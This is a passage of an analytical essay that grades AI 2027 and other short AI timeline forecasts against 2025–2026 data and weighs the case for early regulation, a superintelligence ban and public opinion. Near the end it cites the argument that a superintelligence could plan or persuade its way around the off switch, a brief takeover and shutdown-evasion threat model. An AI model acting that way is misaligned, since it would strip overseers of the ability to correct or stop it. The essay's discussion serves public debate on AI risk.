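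### What the scenario said about 2025 and 2026

The scenario's details are easier to grade than its ending. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with events and concludes that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in, and the August update put it between 70% and 90%.

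Individual predictions differed widely from the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June as predicted. METR's time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace in the chart published with the scenario, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace in the corrected chart.

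AI 2027's written descriptions of 2025 were mostly accurate. It predicted that AI assistants would be unreliable and that few people would use them, while coding agents would quietly start to change programming. It was wrong about the race between companies, because it expected one company to lead by three to nine months and its writers estimate that the real lead was no more than two months.

Grading descriptive forecasts involves a lot of opinion. The scenario says that AIs in 2025 "function more like employees", and its authors graded that passage as fairly accurate because of the success of coding agents. AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's very similar forecast, that agents would join the workforce, as a miss. Both verdicts are defensible, which is a good reason to prefer numerical forecasts when judging accuracy.

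The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centres. The measure closest to the scenario's plot is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the authors' own estimate of it for the end of 2025 was only 17% of what they had predicted. The objection was strong in early 2026, but revenue has since overtaken the scenario's forecast, and the speed-up may have too.

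| What *AI 2027* had for 2026 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Leading company earns at a rate of $55 billion a year | Anthropic reached $65 billion in July |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by December | Estimates for overall progress run from about 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by December | Roughly 10 to 15 hours, if it has kept doubling every 3.6 to 4.3 months since April |
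| China merges its AI projects into one national effort | No sign of it by August |

The revenue figure comes from a Financial Times report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The research figures can't be compared directly, because the scenario's 1.9 applies to software alone and overall progress also depends on computing power. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, software research going 1.9 times as fast would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 1.7, which they say puts reality five months ahead of the scenario, but if the true figure is 1.3, reality is behind.

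The time-horizon forecast is more clearly wrong. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was 3.1 hours in April, and it would have had to double every six or seven weeks to reach three working weeks (120 hours) by December. The scenario was nearly right about the pace of progress in 2025, but it predicted a far sharper acceleration in 2026 than METR has measured.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that also predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its main predictions to be on track and four still open or too early to grade. The essay's clear error was its forecast that freely downloadable models would fade.

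### Is there a pattern?

Forecasters are often said to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate its effects on the world. The claim about benchmarks is mostly right for recent years, but it depends on which forecasters were surveyed. Epoch AI graded the survey for 2025 in which Cotra came third. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

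| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

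Forecasters who already expected fast progress were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so their errors were small on average. The superforecasters and researchers of 2022 expected much less progress and underestimated it by a wide margin.

Even a group of forecasters enthusiastic about AI expected only about half the revenue that AI companies reached, and the revenue forecast for 2026 in *AI 2027* was also too low. Forecasts have more often overestimated how quickly people and institutions would respond to AI. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, few Americans named technology as the main national problem, and China did not centralise its AI research on the schedule in *AI 2027*.

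It is too early to judge Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, because several of those years remain. A Stanford study listed in *The Wire* found that jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 19% relative to other occupations.

The little evidence available doesn't support the idea that people who were right about benchmarks can also predict when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents with long timelines did about as well as those with short ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks.

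No forecast whose outcome is known closely matches Bengio's claim. Simon's and Musk's were about much higher thresholds, and Hinton's was about one profession. The many failed forecasts are also weaker evidence than they look, because human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. If it arrives in 2032, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, however well reasoned, and the record up to 2026 would look the same as it does now. The failures do show that eminent researchers can be very confident and wrong by decades.

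The next few deadlines will test forecasts closer to Bengio's. Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that it is unclear what probability the company puts on this and that outsiders may struggle to judge the result if the best models stay private. The AI Futures Project authors' forecasts for TED-AI can be scored at the end of 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, the author who gave it a 35% chance will score 0.12 and the one who gave it 65% will score 0.42. If it has, the scores will be reversed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

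## How the short forecasts have been received

Scientists, politicians and the public have had to respond to short forecasts years before anyone can check whether they were right. Some want a ban on superintelligence, and others dismiss the subject. Few say which date or threshold they have in mind.

### Scientists for and against a ban

The best-known response from scientists is the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hardin lists Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the physicist Frank Wilczek among its signers. The signers also include people from opposing political sides, such as Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security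 adviser Susan Rice. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's page for the statement showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

People could sign the Statement without believing in a short timeline. On timing, it says only that many companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. Hardin goes further in the press release, writing that leading AI experts believe such systems are less than ten years away. Some do, but the typical researcher in the large surveys expected even HLMI to take longer. The release also defines superintelligence less strictly, as AI that outperforms all humans at “most cognitive tasks”, whereas the Statement says “essentially all”.

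Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the institute, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI developers to sign and none did. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement didn't require them to do anything specific, whereas a ban would forbid what their companies are trying to build. One person at a top company told Tegmark he would sign if he weren't worried about his career, so a missing name doesn't always mean disagreement.

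Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. As Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball argued that enforcing it would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue if developers first had to prove it safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed. Tegmark replied that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined “child” or “labour”. Ball answered, reasonably, that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

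The signers also don't fully agree on what they signed. Russell described the text as “not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense”, which is hard to reconcile with its call for a prohibition.

How burdensome a ban would be depends on how soon superintelligence could be built. Mowshowitz points out that the loudest critics don't expect it in the next few years, and if they are right, a sensible version of the ban would hardly affect anyone for years. Ball's worry about enforcement matters most if superintelligence is close, because governments would then have to identify and stop the projects close to building it, but the danger would also be greatest then.

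In June 2026 more than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which warned governments not to “believe the hype” about AI solving complex mathematical problems, according to Futurism. Leiden University (2026) soon counted more than 2,300 signatories. Five months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Declaration's points about human understanding and shared standards don't depend on how good AI is at proofs. But its warning was about what AI could already do, and a government that had read it as a forecast would have been badly misled.

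### What governments did

In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and “now we expect this to happen already next year” (The National, 2025). RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that more than 70 scientists asked her in November to withdraw the claim. They objected that she had relied on the marketing of technology executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and was close to enabling a speculative bubble.

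A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, put the number of signers at over 200. They argue that the same speculation now appears in the Commission's AI Continent plan, its programme for building up European AI.

Von der Leyen's forecast has held up better than the scientists probably expected. By the end of 2026, AI could do research mathematics but still failed at a lot of ordinary office work, so whether she was right depends on what "human reasoning" covers. The complaint about her sources is fair either way, because someone who sells chips has a financial interest in predicting that AI will soon need more of them.

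On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk echoed him. Two days later, US President Trump wrote six social media posts about AI, calling the idea that it would take over the world a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail necessary was a “STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT”. He also said the country couldn't afford to lose the AI race with China, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report.

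On 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a “Super Intelligence Force”, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). National intelligence director Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the force will consult, ranging from AI companies to religious organisations.

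That is a big change of tone in 20 days, but it is weak evidence that Trump now expects superintelligence soon. Midterm elections were a month away, and AI data centres had become a major issue in them, so he may have set up the task force to calm voters rather than to prepare for a new technology.

Europe and China both called for guardrails in the same month, according to Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026). But the Chinese warning that AFP describes wasn't about human-level AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and singled out the hacking abilities of existing American models. Much of the official alarm in 2026 was similar. It followed the attack on Hugging Face and would have made sense even if AGI were decades away.

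### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute released a US poll along with the Statement. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because someone who wants regulation, or has no opinion, may still want the US to develop it first. The 64% figure is fairer, though it comes from a group that was campaigning for that answer.

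People can want a ban on superintelligence without expecting superintelligence. They also seem to find it easier to imagine powerful AI doing other people's work than their own. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, Americans were far more likely to expect a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030 than to expect it to be able to do most of their own job by then.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure by late 2025. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that extinction warnings have had little lasting effect partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Underestimating exponential growth would also make people's timelines too long if METR's curve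 continues. The paper came out ten months before the alarm of September 2026, when campaigners had actual incidents to talk about.

### Why an unlikely date could still justify action

Bengio doesn't think governments have to believe his forecast in order to act on it. He gave his reasons in July 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Put as a list of premises, the argument is roughly this:

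1. AI that surpasses people could do enormous harm, up to human extinction, and nobody yet knows how to make sure it behaves as intended.
2. Nobody can rule out that it will arrive within a few years.
3. Laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, if not decades.
4. Starting now costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

*Conclusion: governments should start now, even if an early arrival is unlikely.*

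Evaluating the fourth premise requires numbers. Let *p* be the chance that such AI arrives before governments would otherwise be ready, *q* the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk that early preparation removes, and *L* the loss. Preparing early is worth up to *p* × *q* × *r* × *L*. If *p* is 10%, *q* is 5% and *r* is 20%, that is 0.1% of the loss. Even if the loss were only one year of the world's economic output, roughly $100 trillion, preparing early would be worth up to $100 billion.

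Extinction would be bad enough to easily justify modest measures such as independent testing. Stopping AI for ten years is harder to justify, because it could cost many trillions of dollars and delay medicine that would have saved lives. Bengio accepts that slowing down might mean finding a cure for cancer “a bit later” and thinks the delay would be worth it. Whether it is depends on the length of the delay as well as the size of the risk.

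Nobody knows these probabilities, so Bengio proposed in his 2023 FAQ to average the answers from a poll of experts. Averaging gives worried experts a lot of influence. If half the experts put the risk at 0.1% and half at 10%, the average is about 5%. That is the right way to calculate an expected loss if both groups are equally credible, but the average will be too high if most of the people who answer the poll are worried ones.

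In October 2025 Bengio said more bluntly that some catastrophes are so bad that even a 1% chance of them is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). A forecaster can reach a 1% chance of catastrophe without expecting human-level AI soon. LEAP's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039, and Bengio cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. Multiplying the two gives 1%, though this is only a rough illustration because the researchers weren't asked about AGI by 2039 in particular.

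Taken literally, Bengio's remark isn't enough to decide what to do, because a pause might also carry a 1% risk of something terrible, for instance if it gave the lead in AI to a government that would abuse it.

### Pascal's wager, distraction and false alarms

Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as though God exists because the possible loss is infinite. If the possible loss is large enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any sacrifice to prevent it. Bengio replies that 5% is far higher than the tiny probabilities that make the wager absurd, and that his argument works with finite losses.

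That is a good answer about the size of the danger, but it doesn't show that early preparation would reduce it much. Rules written years ahead might fit the eventual technology badly. If they removed only a thousandth of the risk instead of a fifth, the 0.1% above would fall to 0.0005%, and the comparison with Pascal would start to look fair.

Another complaint is that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Melanie Mitchell said this in 2024. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, went through the complaint premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. They note, for example, that California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the complaint predicts. (Uuk works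 for the Future of Life Institute, so he isn't neutral.)

Better evidence comes from experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. They showed different headlines to more than 10,000 people in the US and UK. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Passing laws on both kinds of risk at once is harder than worrying about both, however, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Bengio adds that both camps want governments to regulate AI, so they would do better to work together.

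The objection about false alarms is harder to answer. In March 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Mowshowitz welcomed it at the time but now thinks he was wrong to, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about future AI. Politicians can lose credibility in the same way. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen warned that repeating executives' claims could undermine the Commission's work as a regulator, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

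Someone who gives an event a 10% chance isn't proved wrong when it doesn't happen. But newspapers and opponents tend to leave out the 10%, so this defence often fails even though it is correct. Forecasters can reduce the problem by always giving the probability, and by asking mainly for measures that would be useful whenever human-level AI arrives.

The last objection is that talk of short timelines helps the companies Bengio wants to restrain. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature* which argued that doomsday talk encourages investment and drives countries to race. They found no evidence that it had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. AFP also reported in September 2026 that stocks fell amid the alarm, which counts against the objection.

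These replies address fear of AI but not predictions that human-level AI is near. An investor who hears that AI might kill everyone may well sell, but one who hears that it could do most office work by 2030 has a reason to buy. Von der Leyen's speech, which came after the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, clearly shows executives' short timelines reaching a debate about public money.

Short timelines can also speed up the race between countries. Bengio answers that a superintelligence nobody controls would threaten both China and the US, which gives them a reason to cooperate. That should persuade leaders who accept the danger. But leaders who believe superintelligence is near and think the danger is a hoax have a strong reason to go faster, so warning them could do more harm than saying nothing.

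### What each mistake would cost

The opposite mistake is to act as though there were decades left. One argument for waiting is that people will have plenty of chances to step in later. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one, and Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the threat and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can intervene before superintelligence exists, but they doubt that intervening would work afterwards, because a system better than anyone at planning and persuasion could find ways around the off switch.

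Intervening beforehand requires someone to notice in time, which is hard if companies keep the decisive model in-house. If a treaty takes eight years to negotiate and governments start when human-level AI looks two years away, they would finish six years too late.

| | AI surpasses most people by 2030 | It takes until 2050 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Governments prepare now | Some tests, laws and agreements exist, perhaps not enough | Early spending, some badly fitting rules, delayed benefits, lost credibility |
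| Governments act as though there were decades | No time for laws or treaties, so companies decide | Little lost, and better-informed rules later |

If being caught unprepared is *k* times as bad as preparing too early, preparing is the better choice whenever the chance of an early arrival is above 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 5% for *k* = 19 and 50% for *k* = 1, and it differs from one measure to the next. Testing new models is cheap and easy to undo, so a small chance is enough to justify it. A worldwide ban enforced by the kind of organisation Ball fears would require a much higher chance.

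The same calculation applies outside government. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 and stopped training radiologists, today's shortage would be far worse. Hinton would have needed to be nearly certain of his forecast to justify that advice. Hospitals can't quickly replace a missing generation of doctors, but surplus radiologists could have moved to other medical work.
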